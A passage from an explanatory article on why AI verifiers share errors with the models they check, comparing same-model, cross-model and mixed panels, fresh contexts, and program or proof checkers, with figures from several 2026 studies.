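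On average, 59.9% of repairs failed when the services shared an error and 59.2% failed when they had separate errors, a difference small enough to be chance. But all eight services failed on 117 of 1,677 problems (7.0%) when they shared an error, compared with 77 (4.6%) when they had separate ones. If the services had failed independently, all eight would have failed on at most 1.5% of problems. Much of the overlap therefore occurred even when the errors differed, and sharing an error added to it.

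The study did not meet its own criteria for success. The analysis weighted the problems differently from the plan. The researchers also left out a required check before collecting data, and the study would have failed that check. They chose the comparison of all-eight failures after the main analysis. A repair counted only if it had exactly the right format, so some failures may have been formatting mistakes. The result is a plausible sign that shared inputs concentrate failures, but the study needs to be repeated.

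### Does a different model help?

One clear advantage of using a different model as the verifier is that it isn't checking its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that every verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. The verifiers weren't told which model had written each answer, and the effect remained after allowing for how persuasive each model's errors were in general.

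Errors from different models are still far from independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of about 0.9 between two samples from the same model and about 0.6 between two different models. Whether the two models came from the same family made no clear difference. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

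Lower correlation may also do little to reduce the number of errors that get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 open models. They read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

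A more accurate verifier can be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's. By the formula for joint errors, two models that each accept 20% of false claims jointly accept 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. If each accepts only 10%, they jointly accept 4.2% even at 0.36.

Mixing strong and weak models involves the same trade-off. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three newest models.

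In a test closer to everyday use, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better a reviewer than Claude.

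### Fresh contexts, other methods and programs

A fresh context removes errors caused by text the model has already written, as it did with running totals, but not errors caused by the model's training. Song found that reviews in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work, scored 28.6% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the original session. The difference was not significant.

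Asking for more reasoning isn't a reliable way to make errors independent either. When Kohli's judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456. Solving the problem by a different method is more likely to reveal a mistake. In the egg problem, for example, a model could check 16 − 7 = 9 by adding the eggs back up. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can usefully check its own answer if it looks up a specific source, recalculates a disputed value or compares several attempts that disagree.

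The evidence is strongest for programs, which in Ma and Zhang's experiment corrected wrong votes that further reasoning by the same model hardly ever changed. A program doesn't repeat the model's arithmetic slips, and a proof checker rejects an invalid step even if it resembles a valid one. For the steps they cover, these tools can remove most of a model's blind spot, which helps more than any number of extra opinions from similar models. Errors can still remain in anything the program or formal statement takes from the model unchecked.

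### Errors that every attempt inherits

A misread question or a wrong plan is the worst case, because the attempts and the checks all start from it. Suppose a model overlooks the four eggs used for baking and writes 16 − 3 = 13 and 13 × 2 = 26. Every sample that continues from this plan will reach $26. A calculator will confirm both lines, and a proof checker will accept them if the model has written the same misreading into the formal statement. The correlation for this error is 1, so a vote among these samples is no more reliable than a single sample.

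The loss doesn't necessarily grow with the length of the chain. If a model misreads the question in 2% of runs and everything else works perfectly, the success rate is 98% at any length. The rate declines with length only if longer problems require more decisions of this kind. With one such decision every 100 steps, each wrong 2% of the time, the success rate is at most 82% after 1,000 steps and 13% after 10,000.

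A system has to return to the question to correct a wrong plan. It can sample several plans in fresh contexts and compare them, which works if it reads the question correctly in most attempts. If it misreads the question in most attempts, the correction has to come from another source, such as a test case with a known answer, the person who asked the question, or the human-written checks in *VeriHarness*, which can reveal a requirement missing from every attempt.
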